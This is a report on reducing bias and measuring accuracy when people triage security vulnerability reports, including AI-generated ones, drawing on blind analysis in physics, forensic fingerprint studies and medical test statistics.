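The model's verdict is the hardest thing to hide, because a model normally writes a report only when it thinks it has found a flaw. To hide the verdict, the coordinator has to mix in claims that the model considered and rejected, worded in the same way as the findings. If only one claim in ten is a rejected one, the reviewer can assume that the model believed any given claim and be right nine times out of ten. An even mix prevents this, but it requires 100 rejected claims for every 100 findings, instead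 of about 11. Some of the extra work may be useful, since some of the rejected claims could be real flaws.

### How physicists hide the answer

*Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes an early case of blinding. The physicist Dunnington was measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, and the result depended on an angle in the apparatus. Dunnington measured that angle accurately only after finishing the analysis and preparing to publish. Until then, Dunnington couldn't tell whether the result was close to the expected value, and so couldn't stop looking for mistakes as soon as the answer seemed right.

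Researchers on the Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, which measures the magnetism of a particle called the muon, hid the result in two ways. They shifted the detectors' master clock from 40 MHz to an undisclosed value between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz. *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) explains that each analysis group also chose a phrase, which a program converted into a hidden shift of the group's result, usually by no more than 24 parts per million. The experiment's final uncertainty was 0.127 parts per million, so a hidden shift could be almost 190 times as large.

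The groups removed the blinding in two stages. Once each group had finished its cross-checks and estimated its errors, they all adopted the same hidden shift so that they could compare results without knowing the true value. They removed that shift and the clock offset only after deciding to publish. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026) also reports that independent reviewers examined the work of all five teams before the first stage. Two triagers could similarly compare their verdicts on the caption report before either sees the model's verdict.

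The program always produced the same shift from the same phrase, so a group could presumably have worked out its own shift. The software part of the scheme therefore protects against unconscious bias more than against cheating. That protection is sufficient for most triage, where putting a rating in a closed file is enough if reviewers are honest.

The evidence that blinding improves physics is mostly anecdotal. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) describes a group that claimed to have discovered free quarks after correcting its raw data and choosing which experimental runs to accept. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested a blind analysis, and the group published no further results on free quarks. In 2015 the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter argued in *Nature* for wider use of blind analysis as a remedy for bias across the sciences, according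 to Stanford News (2015).

*Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) calls blinding overkill. Supporters of blinding point to historical plots in which the accepted value of a quantity stays steady for years and then jumps, as if each team had steered towards the previous result. The paper replies that the jumps coincide with large gains in accuracy, so new techniques could explain them. The researchers who published the plots concede that they can't say conclusively whether bias was at work. The paper also warns that blinding can make systematic errors much harder to find and can prevent physicists from noticing unexpected events in the hidden data. These risks are smaller in triage if the coordinator hides only opinions, such as a severity rating of "critical", because the reviewer can still inspect every line of the library.

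### Fingerprint examiners who judged the same prints twice

A fingerprint examiner compares a mark from a crime scene, often smudged or incomplete, with a clear print from a known person. Like a reviewer triaging vulnerability reports, the examiner has to reach a verdict on imperfect evidence and may hear a lot about the case that is irrelevant to that verdict.

Dror and Charlton (2006), in *Why Experts Make Errors*, gave six fingerprint experts pairs of prints that each expert had already judged in real cases, half as matches and half as exclusions. The experts believed the cases were new. Some pairs came with extra information, such as a confession or conflicting evidence, and others came without any, as a control. The experts changed six of their earlier verdicts in 48 trials, and only two experts were consistent throughout. Changes were most common on difficult pairs and when the expert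 had extra information.

Since the prints and the people were the same, the changes must have come from either the extra information or ordinary inconsistency. Six changes are too few to measure how much each cause contributed.

A companion study by Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006) used a much stronger suggestion. Five experts each received a pair of fingerprints that they had earlier called a match, along with a story linking the pair to a notorious false match in a terrorism case. According to the British Psychological Society, only one expert still called the pair a match, three said the prints didn't match, and one couldn't decide.

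These experts had reason to be doubtful, because a pair of prints known as a famous error probably doesn't match. But their task was to report what the prints showed. A court that hears both the story and an expert verdict influenced by it counts the same evidence twice. A maintainer does the same by putting a suspicion in the prompt and then citing that suspicion again as evidence.

Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) tested what happens when one expert checks another's work, which neither of the other studies did. In *Testing for potential contextual bias effects during the verification stage*, they divided 43 specialists into three groups and gave them the same six comparisons. One group saw only the prints. Another also saw a report containing conclusions. The third believed it was checking the conclusions of an internationally recognised expert on a real case.

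The specialists who saw a verdict gave significantly fewer definite conclusions than the control group, and fewer wrong ones. When the researchers ran a similar experiment with 86 medical students, however, the students tended to follow wrong suggestions.

This is the best evidence that an earlier verdict doesn't always mislead reviewers. It may only make an experienced triager more cautious. That caution can still do harm, because a reviewer who answers "can't tell" about a real overflow may leave it in the library. The students' result also suggests that blinding matters more for newcomers, such as a volunteer reviewing memory errors for the first time.

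### The Mayfield misidentification

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police recovered a fingerprint from a plastic bag containing detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. On 19 March, the FBI's laboratory identified the print as belonging to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and the FBI arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield was free the next day. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, examines how the error happened.

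A computer search of the FBI's fingerprint database returned Mayfield as a candidate. Such a search returns the prints that most resemble the mark, whether or not the true source is in the database, so it tends to find the innocent people whose prints are most likely to confuse an examiner. An AI scanner that searches a million lines of code for overflows similarly finds both real overflows and the safe functions that look most like them.

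The first examiner, Terry Green, listed 15 features that the mark shared with Mayfield's print. Ten of them also matched Daoud's finger, an extremely unusual coincidence, and the other five matched nothing on it. None of those five was among the seven features Green had marked for the computer search before he saw Mayfield's print. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General concluded that Green had reasoned backwards, seeing features in the clear print and then finding them in blurred parts of the mark. A reviewer who reads the model's explanation before the code could make the same mistake and see a missing check in a function that is only hard to follow.

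Two more FBI examiners, John Massey and Michael Wieners, knew the earlier verdict when they agreed with the identification. An international panel that the FBI convened after the error called their examinations "tainted" by that knowledge.

The Inspector General was more cautious and didn't find sufficient evidence that the FBI's verification procedures had kept Massey from disagreeing. Massey declined an interview and left no notes, but other witnesses described a careful examiner who waited for the original inked prints before deciding. Wieners admitted that respect for the other two had biased his review, but he wasn't acting as a formal verifier. An outside expert appointed by the court, Kenneth Moses, also wrongly identified Mayfield.

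Workplace pressure can't be the whole explanation, because Moses had no colleagues at the FBI to please. But Moses also knew the verdict, and later described a moment when "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification", so Moses's agreement doesn't show that knowing the verdict was harmless. A blind examiner might still have made the same mistake, because the prints were so alike. The case is therefore stronger evidence for recording one's own analysis first than for blind verification. The five nonexistent features are direct evidence of backward reasoning, but nobody can say what Massey would have concluded without knowing Green's verdict.

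The FBI changed both practices. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), examiners now had to finish and document their analysis of a mark before looking at any known print. They had to record anything new they noticed during the comparison on a second photograph, which left the first record unchanged.

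The laboratory also introduced blind verification for cases that rested on a single conclusion. A supervisor chose a verifier from a different team and supplied unmarked photographs instead of screen images from the database search. The laboratory sent exclusions and inconclusive results as well as identifications for blind verification, so that a verifier couldn't assume the first examiner had found a match. Examiners told the Inspector General that they couldn't guess the original conclusion.

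Examiners had also become more willing to disagree. At the time of the first investigation, Wieners, a unit chief since 2001, had never had to resolve a dispute between an examiner and a verifier, though the unit had made thousands of identifications. By 2011, every examiner the investigators interviewed had been involved in at least a few disagreements. The blind checks may have helped, but the FBI had changed its training, paperwork and way of choosing verifiers over the same years. More disagreement also doesn't prove that the verdicts became more accurate.

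### Releasing information in stages

In sequential unmasking, a procedure from forensic science, an examiner receives information in stages and records a judgement at each stage before seeing more. The FBI's rule about analysing the mark first is a simple version. The patch experiment also had two stages, because it revealed authorship only after participants had chosen. The examiner eventually sees all the information, and the record shows which piece of it changed their mind.

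The following proposal applies the order of the FBI's rule to vulnerability reports. It doesn't come from any published triage procedure. A coordinator splits the caption report into parts, and the reviewer writes an entry before receiving the next part. The entries are invented.

| Stage | What the reviewer works from | What the reviewer might record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare claim | The version, the function and what goes wrong | "The loader probably rejects long captions. 30% likely." |
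| 2. Own analysis | The source code and the project's rules | "Followed the caption from the file to the copy. No check found. 75%. If real, high severity." |
| 3. Proof of concept | The doctored photo | "A clean build halts at byte 65. My patched copy doesn't. 99%." |
| 4. Model's reasoning | The full explanation | "The photographer's name has the same problem. I missed that. Opened a second claim." |
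| 5. Model's severity | The rating "critical" | "Mine stays at high, because someone has to open the photo." |
| 6. Origin | The reporter and the model | "A stranger with a public model. No change." |

The reviewer may revise an earlier answer at any stage, but the old answer stays in the record and the new one needs a reason. A detail from the model's report is a good reason if someone can check it, such as the fact that the preview pane opens photos automatically. The model's rating of "critical" isn't a good reason, because it adds no fact about the library.

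The reviewer sees the model's reasoning after doing their own analysis because if the explanation skips a function, the reviewer may skip it too. They still need to see the reasoning at some point, since without it they would never have learned about the photographer's name. They learn the report's origin last because it is least relevant to whether the library writes past byte 64.

Projects could reasonably swap stages 2 and 3. Running the program on the photo takes minutes and tracing the code may take hours, so a team with a long queue would want to run the program first. This loses little for a memory error, since the build halts regardless of what the reviewer believes. But the reviewer then judges whether an attacker can reach the code while already knowing that the program can crash, which makes it tempting to assume that an attacker can.

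A reviewer can also skip the remaining stages if the function named in the bare claim doesn't exist. If attackers are already using the flaw, the coordinator should give the reviewer everything at once.

Staging records a shift in judgement but can't prevent one. A reviewer who wrote "high" at stage 2 may still move to "critical" at stage 5 and justify the change afterwards. The method also has little experimental support. *Bias is persistent*, a paper on criminal risk assessment, notes that scholars recommend sequencing case information despite a lack of empirical studies.

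Another forensic method hides which item is under suspicion. Instead of one suspect's print, the examiner sees a line-up that includes fillers, which are prints from people with no connection to the case. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* reports two experiments on this method. In the first, line-ups neutralised the effect of case information on novices. The second suggests that line-ups would also reduce errors if laboratories used them only for verification.

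Similarly, the coordinator could give a second reviewer of the caption finding five functions that copy text from files and ask which of them, if any, can overflow. A reviewer who guessed that one was faulty would pick a sound function four times out of five. Finding the missing check independently would support the finding much more strongly than agreeing with the first reviewer's report. The coordinator needs four similar functions that are known to be sound, which may be hard to find.

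### Blinding in code-auditing research

Security researchers already use blinding on a small scale. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) compared five AI methods for finding flaws in 50 functions with known vulnerabilities. A language model judged whether the explanation for each finding matched the known flaw as described in the public record and the patch.

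To check the judge, two doctoral students in security separately assessed a random sample of 50 findings without seeing its decisions. The students agreed with each other on all 50, and the judge agreed with them on 48. Only the students counted the other two as matches.

The 96 percent agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most findings matched no known flaw. The five methods produced 912 findings and 122 correct explanations of a known flaw. If the sample was typical, only about seven of its 50 findings matched a known flaw, and a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the students about 43 times. Two wrong rejections could be more than a quarter of the matches in the sample. That share may be lower, because several findings can match the same flaw and the sample may therefore contain more than seven matches.

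The students also had an easier task than a triager, because they compared explanations with existing patches. A triager reviewing a new finding has no patch. Liu and Böhme specify that the students couldn't see the judge's decisions, but they don't say whether the students could see which method had produced each finding.

Another check in the same paper is closer to real triage, but the paper describes no blinding for it. The researchers inspected the first finding that their own method, CREED, reported for each function. They counted 37 of the 50 as correct. Of these, 23 matched the known flaw and 14 were findings they judged to be other real flaws. Developers had patched 11 of those 14, which is good outside evidence that the flaws were real. The other three rest on the researchers' judgement alone. Blinding would have been useful here. For example, the researchers could have mixed CREED's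 findings with those of the four rival methods and removed the methods' names.

An AI company's own checks can conceal where a report came from but still suggest the expected answer. Carlini and colleagues describe how a final copy of Mythos Preview reviewed each bug report that an earlier copy had written. The prompt concealed the report's origin by presenting it as something a person had received. But the reviewing copy saw the whole report, and the prompt asked it to "confirm if it's real and interesting". A blinded version would give the reviewing copy only the claim and ask whether it is true.

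The FBI's procedure is the most fully documented example of blinding human reviewers in this report, but it comes from a field other than software. Anthropic's published account of its triage doesn't mention blinding the outside firms. Under Chromium's guide, triagers look for signs that an AI wrote the report, which is the opposite of blinding.

### Context, writing style and time

Reviewers need much of a report's context to judge it, as shown by the three findings that curl rejected because of its documentation. So the coordinator should never withhold the version, the build settings, the documentation or the threat model. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* similarly advises physicists to see as much of the real data as possible without being able to tell how it affects the result.

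The person who manages the queue can use a reporter's track record to decide which reports to open first, without showing the reviewer the record or the reason for the order.

Another objection is that reviewers can recognize AI prose by its headings and tone, even after the name is removed from the report. Reducing the report to a bare claim removes most of the style, but whoever rewrites it can introduce mistakes and should keep the original for stage 4. Hiding AI authorship also matters less at a project like curl, where almost every report shows signs of it. It is still worth hiding which person and which model produced the report.

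A project can test its blinding by asking reviewers, after they record a verdict, to guess whether each report was AI-generated. Suppose half of 40 reports came from people working without AI. A reviewer with no clues would guess about 20 correctly, and would get 30 or more right in only about one in 900 such tests. A score of 30 would mean that the reports still contain clues. The FBI's examiners said they couldn't guess, but counting their guesses would have been more convincing.

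The most serious objection to blinded review is that it takes time. Blind analyses in physics usually take longer. When the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General endorsed fuller documentation of fingerprint examinations, it warned that the FBI laboratory would need significantly more staff or fewer cases. The FBI tried creating decoy prints for its blind checks but found this too slow, so it concentrated on the riskiest conclusions instead.

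If staging added 20 minutes to each review, the 6,376 reviews by Anthropic's outside firms would have taken over 2,100 extra hours. Staging a random tenth of them would have added about 210 hours. But reviewers may take more care with reports they know are blinded. The Inspector General raised this problem with an early FBI plan that would have blinded only the first check in each case, and examiners could have told which check that was. Random sampling avoids the problem only if ordinary and blinded reports look the same when they arrive.

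The easiest measure is to hide the severity field until the reviewer has entered their own rating. This adds almost no time, because the reviewer has to choose a rating anyway. Severity is also where reviewers have the least evidence to keep them from anchoring on the AI's rating. Full staging makes more sense for findings that no mechanical test can settle, and for dismissals, where mistakes tend to go unnoticed.

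Blinding also achieves little if reviewers later talk each other out of their verdicts. The Inspector General worried that a formal process for resolving conflicts would let an examiner talk a doubtful verifier into agreeing, and suggested giving the case to new examiners. The FBI kept its process but began recording every disagreement and blind-checking any identification that resulted from one. A triage team could do the same by keeping both original verdicts on file and sending only the claim to a third reviewer.

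### What a hash commitment proves

All these procedures depend on people recording a judgement before they see other information, and outsiders may want proof that they did. A hash commitment provides part of that proof. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and changing one letter of the text produces a very different code. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a long, unpredictable text from its code, or to find a second text with the same code. A person can publish the code now and the text later, and anyone can recompute the code to check that the text hasn't changed.

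Anthropic's ledger held 7,349 such codes on 2 November 2026, made with the standard function SHA-3-512. Before a maintainer hears about a finding, the ledger shows only the code and a date. Once the report goes out, the ledger adds the discovery date, status and severity ratings. It adds the project's name and the type of bug when the disclosure period ends. This lets Anthropic commit to a claim without telling attackers where the flaw is.

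Suppose the code for the caption finding appears on the ledger on 1 October. On 10 October the maintainer objects that the loader rejects long captions. In December Anthropic publishes a report that matches the code. Everyone can then be sure the report existed in exactly that form before the maintainer objected.

The proof counts only from the day the code became public. Anthropic explains that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the code or first listed it. To rely on the date, an outsider needs an independent copy of the ledger from that day.

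A matching code also doesn't show that the finding is true, since the code would match even if Anthropic had committed to a mistaken report. It doesn't show who found the flaw either, or whether the finder had already read about it in a public issue tracker.

Commitments can make a poor forecaster look good, since someone could commit to a hundred guesses and later publish only the ten that were right. The ledger makes this harder because a withdrawn entry keeps its code and date, so readers can count the withdrawals. But the ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, which are fewer than a fifth of its 37,966 candidates, so readers can't tell how many others the company dropped without listing them.

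The ledger also doesn't show whether a firm had seen Claude's severity rating before choosing its own, so it doesn't prove that anyone reviewed a finding blind. Firms could use cryptographic commitments to supply some of that evidence. A reviewer would write down a rating, add a long random string, and send the coordinator a hash of the two. The coordinator would then release Claude's rating. Without the random string, anyone could work out the reviewer's rating by hashing each of the four severity levels. The reviewer would later reveal the rating and the string. If they produced the same hash, that would prove the reviewer had settled on the rating before the coordinator released Claude's, though not that the reviewer hadn't already seen Claude's elsewhere.

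## Measuring whether reviewers get it right

By November 2026, outside firms had confirmed 94.2 percent of the Anthropic findings they had reviewed. Careful firms checking an accurate model could produce that figure, but so could firms that approve almost everything. If 94 percent of the findings in a queue are real, a reviewer who approves every report unread is right 94 percent of the time. To tell that reviewer from a careful one, a team has to measure accuracy on real and false findings separately.

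### Hit rate and false-confirmation rate

A reviewer's hit rate is the share of real findings they confirm, and their false-confirmation rate is the share of false findings they confirm. Neither rate is much use alone, because a reviewer who confirms everything has a perfect hit rate of 1, and one who rejects everything has a perfect false-confirmation rate of 0.

Suppose a reviewer with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-confirmation rate of 0.2 receives 1,000 findings, of which 600 are real.

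| | Real | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 540 | 80 | 620 |
| Rejected | 60 | 320 | 380 |

About 87 percent of the 620 confirmed findings are real. The reviewer also rejected 60 real flaws, which will probably stay in the software because nobody looks at rejected reports again. A second reviewer who approved 62 percent of the reports at random would have the same confirmation rate, but only 372 of the 620 confirmed findings would be real, and 228 real flaws would be rejected.

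The first reviewer's results also depend heavily on the queue.

| Real findings per 1,000 | Confirmed | Real share of confirmations | Rejected | Real share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 235 | 19% | 765 | 0.7% |
| 600 | 620 | 87% | 380 | 16% |
| 940 | 858 | 99% | 142 | 66% |

In the last row, two out of three rejections are wrong, although the reviewer is as good as before. As models get better, a rejection from the same reviewer is more likely to be wrong.

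A team that knows both rates can work back from the confirmations to the share of findings that are real:

$$\text{real share} = \frac{\text{confirmed share} - \text{false-confirmation rate}}{\text{hit rate} - \text{false-confirmation rate}}$$

In the example, this is (0.62 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or 0.6. Nobody has published the rates at which Anthropic's firms confirm real and false findings. If they confirmed every real finding and half of the false ones, they would confirm 94.2 percent of all findings when only 88 percent were real. If they confirmed 95 percent of the real ones and 10 percent of the false ones, the same 94.2 percent would mean that about 99 percent were real.

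Other public counts are even less informative. Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs that its open-source initiative has reported, including reports closed during triage. It puts 1,357 under "reported + confirmed", 213 under fixes still open and 466 under merged fixes. These add up to 2,036, so there is no separate category for rejected reports.

### Verification bias

To calculate a reviewer's hit rate, a team needs to know how many real flaws the reviewer rejected, and it usually doesn't. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes two forms. In partial verification, only some patients receive the definitive test. If doctors order it only after a positive first test, the first test appears to miss less disease and raise more false alarms than it really does. In differential verification, different patients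 receive different definitive tests. For example, one study of lung scans included 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had an angiogram, the standard test for a clot in the lung. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a clot.

Vulnerability triage works much like the lung study, because the only check on a rejected finding is whether anyone complains, which is a weak test. Suppose a reviewer confirms 540 of 600 real flaws and wrongly rejects the other 60, and other people later report five of those 60. The team now knows of 545 real flaws, so it calculates a hit rate of 99 percent when the true rate is 90 percent.

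Researchers often fail to notice verification bias in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54 percent of 112 studies in major medical journals. It also occurs in studies of human judgement. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* examines three studies of how well police officers can tell that someone has taken drugs. In two of them, the researchers sent samples to the laboratory only from people whom the officers had already judged impaired.

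Acceptances and rejections both need checking, as the automated judge in Liu and Böhme's code-auditing study shows. The researchers verified every finding that the judge had accepted as a match for a known flaw, and found one mistake. The judge's two wrong rejections were discovered only because two students had also assessed a random sample.

### Dismissed reports that proved correct

Wrong dismissals are discovered when a reporter persists or attackers start using the flaw. In 2022 a security researcher sent Microsoft evidence of a Windows flaw later known as Follina. The Record's *Debate rages over Microsoft vulnerability practices after Follina, Azure issues* reports that the company first said it was not a security issue, then acknowledged it and released a patch.

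Another Windows flaw, DogWalk, took much longer. Imre Rad reported it in December 2019, and Microsoft declined to fix it about six months later. The company argued that an attacker would have to persuade someone to download and run what amounted to a virus, and that the attack bypassed "no security boundaries". Interest in Follina led another researcher to raise DogWalk again in June 2022, and Microsoft later confirmed that attackers had exploited it, as The Record reported.

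The security company Tenable had a similar argument with Microsoft over the Azure Synapse service. According to Tenable's own timeline in *Microsoft Azure Synapse Analytics Privilege Escalation*, Tenable gave up on 6 June 2022 because Microsoft insisted that the issue had nothing to do with security, and Microsoft told Tenable the same day that it was a security issue.

A newer case remains in dispute. *Microsoft rejects critical Azure vulnerability report, no CVE issued* (Sharma, 2026) describes Justin O'Leary's report that a user with a minor backup role could take full control of a cluster of machines on Azure. Microsoft rejected the report on 13 April 2026, and CERT/CC validated it three days later. O'Leary says that Microsoft dismissed the submission to MITRE as "AI-generated content", and that the attack has since stopped working because of new permission checks. Microsoft maintains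 that the behaviour was expected, that the attacker would already need administrator rights, and that the company changed nothing. Testing the service as it stood in March would settle part of the dispute, but outsiders can no longer do so.

Microsoft's stated objection in all four cases was that the behaviour broke no security rule. Correcting the three verdicts that Microsoft reversed therefore required someone to reconsider what an attacker could do, which rerunning a proof of concept would not have done. The cases became public because someone kept contesting the decisions, so they can't be used to estimate how often dismissals are wrong. Contesting a decision doesn't always succeed either, as when MITRE upheld curl's decision about the dotted hostname.

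### Auditing the rejections

A team can estimate how often it wrongly dismisses reports by rechecking a random sample of the rejected ones. The sample has to be random because a reviewer who picks the cases will pick those that already seem doubtful. A different reviewer should do the recheck and see only the claims, mixed with some from confirmed reports, so that they can't tell which reports the first reviewer dismissed.

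In the worked example, a random sample of 50 of the 380 rejections would contain about eight real flaws. The team would infer that the reviewer had missed about 61 real flaws in total and had a hit rate of 0.90. With a sample that small, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.83 to 0.94. If the sample contained no real flaws, the other rejections could still include about 20.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the same warning about medical tests. The sample must be large enough to contain a fair number of missed cases, and the right size may be hard to know in advance. In the paper's heart disease example, only 97 of 6,745 people with a negative first test had received the definitive test. Medical audits also put healthy people through unnecessary and sometimes risky procedures, whereas rechecking a vulnerability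 report only takes time.

Anthropic's firms had rejected 367 findings by November. Rechecking all 367 would take about two weeks at the firms' May-to-November pace.

An audit of rejections won't catch reports that no reviewer saw. Leong (2026) writes in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* that Apple limited how many reports each researcher can have open at once to cope with invented ones. The Italian startup Bynario says it used an OpenAI model to find a flaw that could give an attacker full control of a Mac, and that Apple's system blocked the report because Bynario had reached its limit. A team with such a limit or an automatic filter should also sample the reports these block.

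### Agreement beyond chance

An audit compares one reviewer's verdicts with another's, but raw agreement between them can be high by chance. If two reviewers each approve 94 percent of reports at random, without reading them, they will both approve about 88.4 percent and both reject about 0.4 percent, so they will agree about 89 percent of the time.

Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

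$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two random approvers score about 0. If they agreed on 95 percent of reports with the same approval rates, they would score 0.56.

Claude and the firms agreed on 88 percent of severity ratings, compared with the 46 percent expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.78. So the lopsided mix of ratings explains only part of the agreement. Anchoring could still explain some of the rest, because kappa doesn't distinguish copied ratings from independent ones, and a reviewer who copied every rating would score 1.

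Kappa also depends on what share of the findings in the queue are real. Suppose two reviewers each have a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-confirmation rate of 0.1, and their errors are independent. Their kappa is about 0.72 if half of the findings are real, but about 0.45 if 94 percent are. A low kappa on a queue of mostly real findings therefore doesn't prove that the reviewers are poor. It is safer to compare kappas only between queues with a similar share of real findings.

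### Seeded controls

To measure both error rates directly, a team needs reports it already knows to be valid or invalid. An organiser can mix these reports, called seeded controls, into the ordinary queue without telling reviewers which they are.

| What the organiser adds | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A report of a known flaw, naming a version that contains it | Confirm | The reviewer misses real flaws |
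| The same report, naming the version with the fix | Reject | The reviewer judged the description and not the code |
| A plausible false report, such as an overflow that an earlier check prevents | Reject | The reviewer stopped before tracing the whole path |

The first two work best as a pair, given to different reviewers. Their wording differs only in the version number, so if reviewers confirm both equally often, the team learns nothing from their verdicts.

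The invented SQLite advisories were in effect an accidental test of whether cataloguers would reject false reports. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the 54 fabricated entries reached the US government's vulnerability database, one of them with the maximum severity score of 10. These 54 failures aren't enough to calculate a false-confirmation rate, because nobody has published how many other invented reports the cataloguers rejected.

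Reviewers in other fields have done poorly at finding seeded errors. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers added nine major errors to each of three medical papers and sent them to reviewers for the journal *BMJ*. The reviewers found about three of the nine on average. Some may have stopped listing errors once they had enough to reject the paper, so the result probably understates what they could find. Triagers avoid this problem because they have to give a verdict on each claim.

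The organiser's answers can be wrong too. *Sifting the Noise* (2026), a study of AI agents that filter out false alarms, took some of its answers from the official patches and the rest from a person with six years of security experience, who could consult other experts. A reviewer who disagrees with that person may be right. When an agent dismisses a real vulnerability, the study counts it separately as a "safety violation", so that the overall accuracy score doesn't hide the most harmful mistakes.

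### Measuring the effect of expectations

Ordinary triage records can't show whether reviewers are biased. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) found that maintainers rejected 23.5 percent of AI-generated reproducers (scripts or inputs meant to trigger a reported bug) and 5.1 percent of other reproducers. The AI-generated ones may have been worse, or maintainers may have judged them more harshly. Without knowing which reproducers worked, researchers can't tell how much each contributed.

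Seeded controls can separate the two if the organiser first asks reviewers what they expect. The photo library's reviewer might say that the caption code probably has memory errors and the colour code probably doesn't. The organiser then seeds real and false reports about both, so that half of the correct answers fit the reviewer's expectation and half contradict it. Suppose the organiser seeds 80 reports, 20 real and 20 false about each piece of code, and the results match the rates assumed earlier for a believer and a doubter.

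| | Real flaws confirmed | False reports confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Code where the reviewer expects flaws | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Code where the reviewer doesn't | 14 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

A reviewer who judged only by the evidence would have about the same rates in both rows. This reviewer confirms 25 percentage points more of the real flaws, and 35 points more of the false reports, when the code already seemed suspect. The 35-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A difference as large as the 25-point one would arise by chance about one time in eleven, so the team would want more reports or more reviewers before relying on it.

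The comparison is fair only if the reports in both rows are equally hard to judge. Flaws in trusted code may be subtler, which is partly why people trust it. The organiser can correct for this by giving the same reports to a second reviewer with the opposite expectations. The test also somewhat understates how accurate experts are in real work, where their expectations are right more often than in a queue built to make them wrong half the time. It still shows how far experts' verdicts follow their expectations when those expectations are wrong.

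Academic journals have run similar experiments. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, asked 75 journal reviewers to referee manuscripts, and those with positive results fared much better than similar ones with negative or mixed results. In an experiment published in 2010, Emerson and colleagues had 210 reviewers judge one of two versions of a fabricated medical trial, which differed only in whether the treatment had an effect. According to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*, reviewers of the positive version found an average of 0.41 planted errors, compared with 0.85 for the other version. They also scored the positive version's methods higher, 8.24 against 7.53, although the two methods sections were identical. A reviewer who welcomes a vulnerability report's conclusion may likewise overlook a mistake in the reasoning behind it.

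### Blind tests in a forensic laboratory

No published account describes unannounced tests of this kind in vulnerability triage, but the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, has run them for years. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes its method. A quality team, separate from the analysts, prepares evidence with a known answer, invents a suspect and sends the evidence in through the police property room. Several police officers let the team make requests in their names. The team notifies the officer after each request, so that the officer doesn't give the test away with a puzzled reply.

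The laboratory already had to run declared tests, but analysts may take more care when they know they are being tested. In a 1977 study that Hundl and colleagues cite, laboratories made more errors of both kinds on blind samples than on declared ones.

Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, Houston's analysts completed 901 blind cases, and the laboratory judged every result satisfactory. The analysts recognised 51 of the cases (about 6 percent) as tests. The perfect score is partly due to how the laboratory marked the results. When analysts searched an item for fingerprints and reported none, the laboratory accepted the result if they had used the right sequence of techniques. *Blind testing in firearms* also reports no unsatisfactory results in the firearms section up to June 2021, but examiners called the evidence inconclusive in about 40 percent of the comparisons that had a definite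 answer. A triager can avoid mistakes in the same way by closing difficult reports as "needs more information". A team should count those closures separately, because a real flaw stays in the software whether its report is wrongly rejected or closed for lack of information.

The blind cases also exposed problems unrelated to the analysts' judgement. In one, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work, and the laboratory added a third check. In another, the quality team had contaminated a sample meant to contain only cocaine, and the analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in it.

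### Time, recognition and consent

The strongest practical objection to seeded controls is that they use up the reviewer time they are supposed to protect. Stenberg estimates that each report takes hours to days of work. At four hours each, the 80 reports in the expectations test would take 320 hours, far too much to ask of a few volunteers. Houston limits blind cases to about 5 percent of each section's work. At that rate, the firms that reviewed some 4,500 of Anthropic's findings between May and November would have handled about 225 seeded reports, enough to measure both error rates well. A project that receives 20 reports a month would get one seeded report a month and need almost seven years to reach 80, so small projects would do better to audit a few rejections. Running the controls also takes staff time, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like Houston's needs at least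 two full-time staff.

Reviewers may also recognise the tests. Houston's analysts noticed handwriting that was too neat for a police officer, consecutive case numbers, and a gun from the laboratory's own collection. A maintainer would recognise an old curl flaw, and anyone can search for a published one. The organiser can use confirmed but unannounced flaws, provided the reviewers are already allowed to see them. The organiser can also test outside firms instead of the people who wrote the code. Houston gives analysts a coffee-shop gift card for spotting a test and fines them a dollar for a wrong guess. Analysts who spot a test have to explain how they recognised it, which helps the quality team improve the next one.

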